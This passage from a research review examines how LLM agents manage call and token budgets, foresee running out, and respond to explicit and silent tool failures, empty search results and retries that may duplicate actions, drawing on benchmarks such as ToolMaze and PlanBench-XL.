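In the experiments described so far, the harness stopped the agent at the cap. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, also tested whether agents stay within a budget when nothing stops them. They took 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark of calls to real web services, and offered the agent 20 tools for each task. They gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 per call and set the budget at 50, which covers fewer than two calls at the average price,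 or about seven calls to the cheapest tool on a typical list.

A run receives its quality score only if its total cost stays within the budget. Otherwise it scores zero. The table compares two OpenAI models. The harness enforced the budget only for the last three methods.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Overspent | GPT-5 nano: solved | Overspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees no prices | 19.1% | 65.5% | 18.1% | 75.3% |
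| Agent sees prices and its spending | 30.9% | 32.8% | 48.5% | 12.4% |
| Fixed quota of calls per tool | 46.4% | 0% | 57.7% | 0% |
| BATS | 53.0% | 0% | 52.8% | 0% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

Price information helped a great deal, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on a third of the tasks, mostly through repeated retries and fruitless exploration. Its average spending was 43, under the budget of 50, so an operator watching only the average would have missed the problem. Even on the 67% of tasks where it stayed within budget, it solved fewer than half.

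INTENT, a method proposed by Liu, Tian and colleagues, checks a call before the harness runs it. A separately trained model simulates the tools and the rest of the agent's plan, assuming every call works. INTENT then divides the price of each planned call by the predicted chance that the call gives the agent the result it needs. If each try succeeds with probability *ρ*, the agent needs 1/*ρ* tries on average, so a call that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20. If the total, multiplied by a caution factor, exceeds the money left, the harness blocks the call and returns the projected plan so the agent can revise it.

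With GPT-5 nano, INTENT solved 93% of the tasks that could be solved within the budget. It used 2.4 times as many tokens as the agent that saw no prices, so it makes sense only when calls are expensive compared with tokens. The test also set tool prices at random, so a cheap tool was as likely to be good as an expensive one. In practice, a paid company database may well be better than a free search, so choosing cheaper tools may work less well than it did in this test.

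More capable models do not necessarily budget well either. Wang and Xu (2026), in *ALLOCBENCH*, gave models a stream of 60 tasks and let them keep only three reusable tools. The best strategy is to wait until a type of task comes up again before making a tool for it. In an abstract version with coloured balls, GPT-5.6 Sol made only 24% of its choices the first time it saw a type. When each choice meant writing a script, it made all of them the first time. This test concerns building tools rather than lookups, but it suggests that a model that budgets well in a simple game may not do so in real work.

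### Do agents foresee running out?

An agent that can tell early that its budget won't be enough can stop, ask for more or change its plan. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this ability separately from the ability to do the task. They recorded every step of an agent's run, then replayed the record to the same model up to each turn and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible.

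For runs that succeeded, the score for a range from *L* to *H*, when the true remaining need was *R*, is

1{*L* ≤ *R* ≤ *H*} · max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*).

A range scores only if it contains the true value, and wider ranges score lower. If the agent needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6 and a range of 400 to 900 scores 0.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. The correlation between doing the tasks well and estimating well was only about 0.35. On the search questions, Opus had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the true value 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet.

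In all 20 combinations of model and setting, incorrect estimates were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used, and their ratings changed sharply only in the last fifth.

Late warnings can still save tokens. Stopping each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. These savings don't count the tokens needed to ask for a prediction at every turn. On the search questions, where most models took two to four turns, the savings were close to zero, and GPT-5.2, Sonnet and Gemini never correctly predicted a failure. The results therefore support early stopping much more strongly for long software tasks than for short lookups.

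Training helps with judging feasibility, the easier half of the problem. After fine-tuning on the puzzle, a small Qwen model judged feasibility correctly about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. But even after further training by trial and error, its estimated ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time.

### Token limits

A token limit covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning between calls. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the largest experiments. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam and mathematics problems.

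*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the experiments in detail. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, five times per task under each of two conditions. When the conversation grew too long, a summary replaced its older parts. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition they learned after each submission whether it was correct. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the highest in common use to the experiment's limit.

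| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small software gains here are consistent with the 25% above because the starting points differ. Most of the improvement on software came at budgets smaller than those evaluators already use. The wide spreads in the first two rows probably reflect differences between models. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points.

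Every model's score on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, levelled off within the test's usual token budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, which is plausible. McFadyen and colleagues also mention the scoring model and the set-up as possible causes. The models had no tools in this test, so the plateau may not hold for a medical agent with a search tool.

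How an agent divides its tokens also affects its success rate. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. Splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, with the pass mark set at the median score, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro the rate rose only from 67% to 70%, because a software repair needs a long unbroken run, whereas a short answer leaves enough tokens for several attempts. The ten-run figures are upper limits for practical use, since a user with ten different answers still has to find the right one.

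The gains also depend on generous scoring, which counts a run as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they were not. People using agents for real research rarely have such feedback.

### Why caps remove long tasks first

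AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. This held across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, even when AISI looked only at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task.

Suppose an agent needs 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it cannot finish any task that would take a person more than 75 minutes, however capable it is, while a limit of 50 million gives it enough for 25-hour tasks. Both limits allow enough tokens for short tasks, so the tighter one lowers scores only on longer tasks. AISI reports a real example, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

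Token limits have a large effect on time horizons, a common way to summarise what agents can do. AISI defines a model's horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on its security tasks, the estimated horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Raising the limit twentyfold made the horizon only about seven times as long, so the token limit is not the only obstacle on the longer tasks.

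Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so the token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in security horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Extra tokens help less as the budget grows. In its earlier work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so going from 5 to 10 million tokens helps about as much as going from 25 to 50 million, with a fifth of the extra tokens. About 8% of the security tasks were solved only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, so the expense comes mainly from repeating many tasks many times.

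Researchers usually draw such curves by assuming that an agent would act the same way under a smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, gave every run a large budget, noted the point *κ* at which the agent first reached its best score in that run, and credited the run with that score at every budget from *κ* upwards. This saves money, but the Budget Tracker results show that an agent told it has few calls can do better than one that isn't. The low end of these curves may therefore underestimate what a budget-aware agent could achieve.

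### Calls and tokens are different limits

Which limit matters more depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues had models answer Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so a call limit would have made no difference, but a larger token budget raised their scores. On a lookup such as the Tarnbrook example, the call limit may matter more, because more thinking won't produce a date of dissolution that the agent has never seen.

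The two limits are still connected, because the model has to read what each call returns. In Liu and colleagues' BrowseComp test at a cap of 100, the calls themselves cost about 1.6¢ per question and the tokens 8.3¢. Token use can also grow much faster than the number of calls, since the harness sends the whole conversation back each time. If every turn adds *m* tokens, then after *n* turns the model has read

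*m* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. At 5,000 tokens per turn, 10 turns come to 275,000 and 20 turns to just over a million. A harness can slow this growth by summarising or deleting old results, which changes how many calls fit within the same token limit.

Evaluators also count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, count only what it writes, so their limits of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens can't be compared directly with AISI's limits, which are in the millions. Alongside the token limit, they capped tool calls at 5, 10 or 20 and counted only successful ones. A call to a broken tool therefore doesn't count toward the call limit, although the agent still uses tokens on the attempt.

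Their method keeps several lines of search open and gives each a value *V* for its progress so far. It picks a line with probability proportional to *V* raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of calls or tokens left, whichever is smaller. If two lines have values 4 and 8, the better one gets two thirds of the picks with a full budget and 94% with a quarter left. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as either calls or tokens run low.

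On four sets of questions that require combining several facts, the open model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.338 using the new method with 5 calls. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs scored 0.194 with 5 calls and 0.334 with 20. With the Qwen3-30B instruct model, the new method scored 0.386 with 5 calls. Voting scored 0.289 with 5 calls and 0.293 with 20, because the model kept repeating the same mistakes.

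Some of the advantage at 5 calls may come from a simple safeguard. If the agent runs out of calls, or nearly runs out of tokens, before proposing an answer, the method makes it answer from what it has found so far. Majority voting can use only the runs that finished. An agent can use up its searches without answering even when it already has the information it needs. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) placed the decisive passage directly in the conversation, but the open model Nemotron still used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

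## What do agents do when a tool fails or finds nothing?

Agents usually react to a tool failure that comes with an error message, but they often miss one that doesn't. Some then retry, some switch tools, and some give up on a task they could still finish. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers make a tool fail at a chosen point and compare the outcome with a clean run, the same task with no injected failure.

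### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of silent failures in *Tools Fail*. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 short arithmetic problems along with a calculator's output. In the broken version, the output had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign, such as 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

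Models did better when they were warned, in a short disclaimer, that the tool could give incorrect answers and were asked to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4.

This is probably the easiest version of the problem, because the models had to judge a single number that they could often work out themselves. An agent that looks up a company's dissolution date usually can't work out the answer itself. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of silent errors in shopping agents, still uses Sun, Min and colleagues' definition of a silent error.

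### One fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice failures while they are busy with a longer task. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and took place in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar settings. In each task, a user made several requests in a row, typically five. The harness ran every task clean and with each of four faults:

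- **Timeout.** The call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool.** The harness removes a tool and reports it as unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter.** The harness rejects the call because of an unknown argument.
- **Silent corruption.** The call succeeds, but the harness alters the reply. It moves a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

Each fault occurred once, usually around the third call. Six models ran all 24 tasks twice under each of the five conditions, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials with a different prompt brought the total to 1,920. Kraishan left out 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool.

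A separate model measured noticing by reading the tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then classifying whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Its classifications matched Kraishan's hand coding on 85.9% of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
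| Wrong value, no error | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit failures overall, and the type of error made almost no difference. The figure for silent failures is less impressive than it looks, because agents also reported problems with more than a quarter of the correct results. If they would have raised those false alarms anyway, the share of silent failures they really caught is about

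(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%.

The same correction lowers the figure for explicit failures only to 88%.

Agents probably could not have detected every silent failure in this test. Some corrupted values were impossible, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. But a share price that is 30% too high looks like any other share price, and an agent with no second source has little reason to doubt it.

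### Recovery, repeated calls and the 15-call cap

Kraishan scored recovery separately from noticing. Let *S* be the final state of the environment after a run with a fault, and *S*₀ the final state after the same model's clean run of that task. Their agreement is

*A* = (fields with the same value in *S* and *S*₀) / (fields in *S*₀),

and the agent has recovered only if *A* = 1. Models vary from run to run, so even two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This is the figure to compare the faults with.

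| Condition | Recovered | Same tool 3+ times in a row | Stopped at 15 calls | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.3% | not defined | 23.2% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 21.4% | 24.8% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 12.5% | 29.3% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 17.6% | 31.7% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 60.4% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 0.6 |

Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, but it is less clear how much of that drop was due to the agents. Kraishan chose the missing tool from those used in the task's reference solution and describes its loss as the one fault no retry can undo, but also writes that later calls behaved normally. If the tool stayed missing, the clean state may have been impossible for any agent to reach on some of these tasks.

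The 60.4% for silent corruption is also weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. The harness altered only what the agent read and left the environment intact, so an agent could count as recovered even if it told the user the wrong account balance. In a lookup task, that answer is all the user gets. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found something similar with faults copied from real production incidents. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of the runs with spreading errors still passed.

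After a fault, agents rarely got stuck repeating an identical call. Up to 22.2% of runs had three or more calls in a row to the same tool, but the agent nearly always changed the arguments, and at most 1.8% of runs had three or more identical calls in a row. Kraishan did not define repetition for clean runs, and some tasks may need several calls to one tool, so the fault can't be assumed to explain all of the 22.2%.

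The 15-call cap also affects these results. Nearly a quarter of clean runs reached it, so "recovered" here means recovered within 15 calls. The number of extra steps is probably underestimated, because runs could not continue past the cap.

Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed a fault (55.6%) or not (55.7%), but this comparison is misleading because they often missed silent corruption, which was one of the easier faults to recover from. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed it. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

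### Do reasoning models handle failures better?

The six models formed three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which thinks at length before it acts, and an ordinary model from the same family. The table shows the reasoning model's result minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
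| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 thinking and instruct | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Reasoning models noticed fewer faults but changed their approach more often. The small difference in recovery could easily be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that extra thinking may help a model come up with another action more than it helps it check a value.

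Another explanation is that reasoning models notice problems just as often but mention them less. Kraishan measured noticing by what the agent wrote, so an agent that changed its next call without mentioning the problem would count as not having noticed it. That would produce this combination of less recorded noticing and more replanning. The Qwen pair also accounts for much of the difference, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not run. The result is a reason not to assume that reasoning models are safer when tools fail, but three pairs are too few to show that reasoning makes agents less observant.

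### Crossing visibility with persistence

Kraishan's explicit faults all came with an error message, but a retry could help with only some of them. Zhu and colleagues vary these two properties separately in ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. A task might ask the agent to find a share price, convert it into euros and send the result to someone. The agent has 25 steps. Each task is run without failures and with four kinds of failure, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent.

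In ToolMaze, explicit failures return error codes such as 503 or 404. Silent failures return a normal-looking reply that breaks the laws of physics, contradicts itself, answers a different question or leaves out a required field. A transient failure affects only the first call. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, and in those tasks ToolMaze counts stopping and reporting a permanent failure as a success.

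The success rate is the share of all runs that end correctly. The recovery rate looks only at runs that met the failure. Let *eᵢ* be 1 if run *i* met it and 0 otherwise, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if the agent responded with a valid recovery: a retry, another route, or a justified stop. Then

recovery rate = Σ *eᵢrᵢ* / Σ *eᵢ*.

If the failure occurs in 380 of 400 runs and the agent recovers in 95 of those 380, the recovery rate is 25%. The recovery rate may differ from the task success rate because an agent can recover and still fail the task through a later mistake.

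Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest clean success rate, 77%. The table gives its success rate under each failure, first with a standard prompt and then with a prompt that warned about failures.

| Failure | Standard prompt | Failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 49% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27% | 39.5% |
| Silent, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25.25% |

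Of 400 tasks, Sonnet completed 308 when no tool failed, 196 when one tool returned a temporary error that a single retry would have cleared, and 108 when the error was permanent. When the failure was silent, Sonnet completed 23 tasks if it was temporary and 24 if it was permanent. This small difference would be expected if the agent rarely noticed that there was something to retry.

With the standard prompt, Sonnet's recovery rates for permanent failures were 27.7% when the failure was explicit and 7.1% when it was silent, close to its success rates. Sonnet therefore seems to have failed tasks mostly because it did not recover from the tool failure, and less because of later mistakes.

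Larger models did not close this gap. Among the six open models tested, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of about 18 points in clean success but only 5 in recovery. Six models from several families are weak evidence of a trend, though the difference is large.

### Why did a warning help in one test and not in the other?

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Noticing rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary version and 2.5 points in the reasoning version, but neither increase was distinguishable from chance. Noticing of silent failures fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. The two tests differ in nearly every way that could affect the results.

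| | Kraishan | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | Already asks the agent to keep going if a tool behaves unexpectedly | Does not mention failures |
| Added text | Check whether each result is as expected | Tools may fail; check that data makes sense; other tools may work; stop and report if none does |
| Silent failures | Mostly plausible changes | Often absurd or contradictory replies |
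| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions | Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What improved, or didn't | The agent's remarks about the result | Completed tasks |

Sonnet's largest gain, 26.5 points, came on explicit transient failures, where the error was plainly visible. The longer prompt must therefore have changed how Sonnet responded to errors as well as whether it noticed them. A sample message in that prompt mentions that a tool returned bad data "after retry", which hints that the agent should retry first. Kraishan's standard prompt already told agents to carry on after unexpected behaviour, so some of this benefit was probably present before the extra line was added.

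For silent failures, the kind of error seems to matter more. A check for sensible data can catch a negative stock count but not a price that is 30% too high. Asking an agent to compare a result with its expectation does little if it has none. The broken calculator fits this explanation, because the models could often estimate the correct answer.

Model capability matters as well. In ToolMaze, the failure-aware prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on silent transient failures from 6.75% to 43.25% but barely changed MiniMax-M2.7's, which went from 9.5% to 9.25%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, might also have gained little from the longer prompt. Neither study tried the other's wording, so their results can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

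Two further points weaken this contrast. Kraishan ran only about 96 silent-failure trials for each prompt, so a real gain of ten points could have gone unnoticed. Some of ToolMaze's gain on permanent failures may come from telling agents that they may abort, which only the failure-aware prompt does. The standard prompt requires them to complete every part of the task. Permission to abort can't explain the gains on transient failures, where a retry was enough.

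### When recovery needs a new route

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder environment than ToolMaze, where the agent can see its tools. Here the agent has to search 1,665 shop-related tools for the ones it needs. Each of the 327 tasks requires a minimum of five to nine calls, and the agent has 100 turns. In the disrupted version, the harness replaces some necessary tools with one of three kinds of substitute. The first returns a visible error. The second returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna". The third does a related job, such as looking up an order's status when the agent needs the refund status. There is always at least one working way to complete the task.

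GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with no disruption. It solved about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest available. Wrong values returned without an error hurt performance more than visible errors or lookalike tools did in every model that Liu, Lin and colleagues compared under these conditions.

In the run records, agents passed the wrong value into a later call after 42.2% of silent failures. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. No agent passed on an error message as if it were data. Agents rarely chose lookalike tools, which made up at most 3% of the substitutes any model called. They apparently read tool descriptions more carefully than the values the tools returned.

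Failed runs ended in very different ways depending on the model. The percentages below are shares of each model's failed runs.

| Model | Most common ending | No disruption | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reports that it cannot find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without reaching an answer | 90.8% | 85.1% |

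Disruption changed how often the models failed much more than how they failed. The way GPT-5.4 ended its failed runs is the least harmful to a user, but it was still a mistake in this test, because the models were told in the prompt that every task had a solution. The same response would be right on a task with no solution. PlanBench-XL contains no such tasks, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 judges when to stop or just gives up easily.

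In the disrupted condition, agents made 71.1% of the unproductive calls in failed runs after they had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. They tended to pick a tool from their latest search instead.

Choosing a ready-made substitute is easier. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), by Sun, Wang and colleagues, has 300 cases in which an important tool has just failed partway through a task. The model sees the unfinished task and a suitable replacement tool, and only has to choose the next action.

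| Model | Switches to the replacement | Retries | Does something else with another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 5.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 24.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 6.3% | 46.3% |

No model declined to act in more than 2% of cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues treat switching tools as the best response, which is reasonable when a replacement is available, although a retry might take less work if the failure is temporary. The results cover only the next action, so they don't show whether the agents would have finished the task.

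### Which models do these tests cover?

The evidence on injected failures comes from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Qwen3 thinking and instruct |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, three Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models |
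| Liu, Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models |

None of these tests included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may well handle visible errors better. Their response to plausible wrong values is harder to guess, because more capability doesn't help if nothing in the tool's reply shows that the value is wrong.

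### Silent failures in real scientific tools

Injected faults might differ from those that occur in practice. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* looked for existing failures in ToolUniverse, a collection that lets agents use scientific databases and programs. Each database has a programming interface, or API, that other software can query, and code called a wrapper passes the API's replies to the agent.

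The audit went as follows.

1. A language model compared each tool's website, documentation, API and wrapper, and listed places where information might get lost.
2. The auditors turned these suspicions into concrete questions and put them to an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.
3. Another agent judged from the record of each run whether the suspected failure had occurred.
4. Two of the auditors checked 198 test cases on 15 tools by hand and repeated the calls.

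The auditors confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases; 52 began in the API and 25 in the wrapper. They warn against reading this as a failure rate for scientific tools, because the test cases targeted suspected problems. But the results show that silent failures are easy to find when someone looks for them.

In several cases, only one or two fields were missing. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, gives the probability that a peptide will kill microbes and the probability that it will damage red blood cells, but the API leaves both out. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned an empty organism field for one model, although its website listed the organism elsewhere.

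These failures are harder to detect than the ones in ToolMaze. Everything the agent receives may be correct and coherent, so the agent would have to know what the website shows to realise that something is missing. Prompting the agent to check whether the data is coherent would probably not help.

The agent in the audit generally told the user about visible problems, such as a refused authorisation, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), models overlooked this possibility even though the descriptions of the office search tools stated that they return at most five results. Models that got back five calendar events assumed there were only five and did not narrow the search to look for more.

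### What happens when a search finds nothing?

Few experiments test not-found results. Fault-injection studies usually change a tool's reply or replace it with an error, and the silent failures listed for ToolMaze do not include a plain "no record found". *Search Engines Never Say No* is the most direct test. It varied what a search tool returned when the answer was not available.

The researchers took 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages. They then removed the passages that contained the answers from a Wikipedia index. An ordinary search tool still returned the five closest passages, none useful for the question. Other versions of the tool returned either an empty list or a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. Another version added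 advice to try a different query or answer "unknown". Agents could search up to eight times.

The table gives the share of these unanswerable questions on which the agent abstained, first for Natural Questions and then for HotpotQA.

| Model | Useless passages | Empty list | Message | Message with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% / 12% | 86% / 97% | 91% / 97% | 95% / 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% / 41% | 25% / 72% | 34% / 80% | 70% / 92% |
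| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% / 2% | 2% / 3% | 2% / 4% | 6% / 5% |
| Search-R1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 5% / 4% |

An empty list had a much larger effect on Qwen3-8B than five useless passages did, even though both were equally uninformative about the answer. The effect on Haiku was in the same direction but weaker, and the advice to answer "unknown" had a greater effect on it. Adding a low-confidence warning to the useless passages made almost no difference to either model. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, nearly always gave an answer whatever the tool returned.

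Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in any of these experiments, almost never abstained. With the plain message, they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory, so users would often have missed a right answer if the models had abstained. They were also wrong on 35% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. Memory would be less reliable for questions about Tarnbrook Joinery than it is for Wikipedia questions.

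Some agents searched again before they answered. On Natural Questions, Sonnet 5.5 averaged 2.2 searches with the ordinary tool and 4.3 when the tool returned a "nothing found" message. Qwen3-32B instead stopped after one such message and abstained on almost every question in both sets.

That looks ideal in this test because every such message was true. In another condition, a language model filtered the search results and sometimes rejected all of them even though the index contained the answer. This happened at least once on 34% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on them fell from 32% to 24%. Part of the drop may have come from the filter removing useful passages in other searches. Still, an agent that gives up after one empty reply will miss records that a better query would have found.

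In the experiment, a true "nothing found" result always meant that the passages were gone, so it did not test whether agents can tell a missing record from a misspelled name, a gap in coverage or a faulty service.

Confirming that something did not happen is even harder. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used agents to find the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions. Some of the hardest questions required showing that an event had not occurred, when the press would hardly have reported it if it had. One was whether the EU or Italy had published a tender for an extension of the Blue-Raman cable by the end of 2025.

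## Which fallback strategies work?

The right fallback depends on why the call failed, whether another tool has the same information, and how many calls are left. Agents often choose badly even when the error is clear, but a short hint about what to do next can help a lot.

| Fallback | Right when | Cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | The failure is temporary and a repeat is safe | One call per try | Repeats of a permanent failure use up the budget, or an action happens twice |
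| Correct the call | The error names the mistake, or other evidence suggests a better value | One call, plus any needed to find the right value | The agent guesses |
| Switch tools | The failure is permanent and another tool has the data | One call, plus any needed to find the tool | The agent doesn't find the substitute, or overlooks it |
| Ask a person | Someone knows or can check what is missing | That person's time, and a call if asking is itself a tool | Nobody answers, or the agent could have found out itself |
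| Answer from memory and say so | The fact is well known | No calls | A guess passes for a looked-up fact |
| Stop and report | No remaining route is likely to work | No calls | The agent gives up too early, or only after wasting its budget |

### Repeating the call

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a response to each common error, mostly in line with ordinary software practice. After a server error, the agent should retry with growing pauses and give up after three or four failures. After a "too many requests" error, it should wait for the time the service specifies. Four attempts are reasonable for a program with no limit on calls, but they would use most of a five-call limit, so a single retry is more sensible there.

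Many models don't retry a failed call even when they should. Woo and colleagues gave six open models simple lookups, such as flight times and parcel locations, and made the first call fail with a temporary error. Five retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, never did. Llama-3.1-8B retried it in 98% of cases, but it also kept calling after errors that retrying couldn't fix, so it seems to retry regardless of the error.

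### Can a repeat do something twice?

The main objection to retries is that the first call may have worked. For example, a payment can go through despite a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that take payments, send email and publish posts. The errors often didn't show whether the action had already happened.

In some runs, the action succeeded but the confirmation went missing. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these runs, because they checked before repeating it. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the first request took effect after a 90-second delay, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Typically, they checked before the request had taken effect, found nothing and tried again.

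Checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀, and the agent always completes the task within a further time *T* if the request never runs. It must then repeat the request by *t*₀ + *T*. Now suppose the request does run, but only after a delay *δ*, and the service's records lag behind events by *λ*. If

*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

the agent sees exactly the same replies in both cases until it has sent the repeat. It therefore sends the repeat in both cases, and in the second the action happens twice.

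Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait led to exactly one execution in only 84% of runs.

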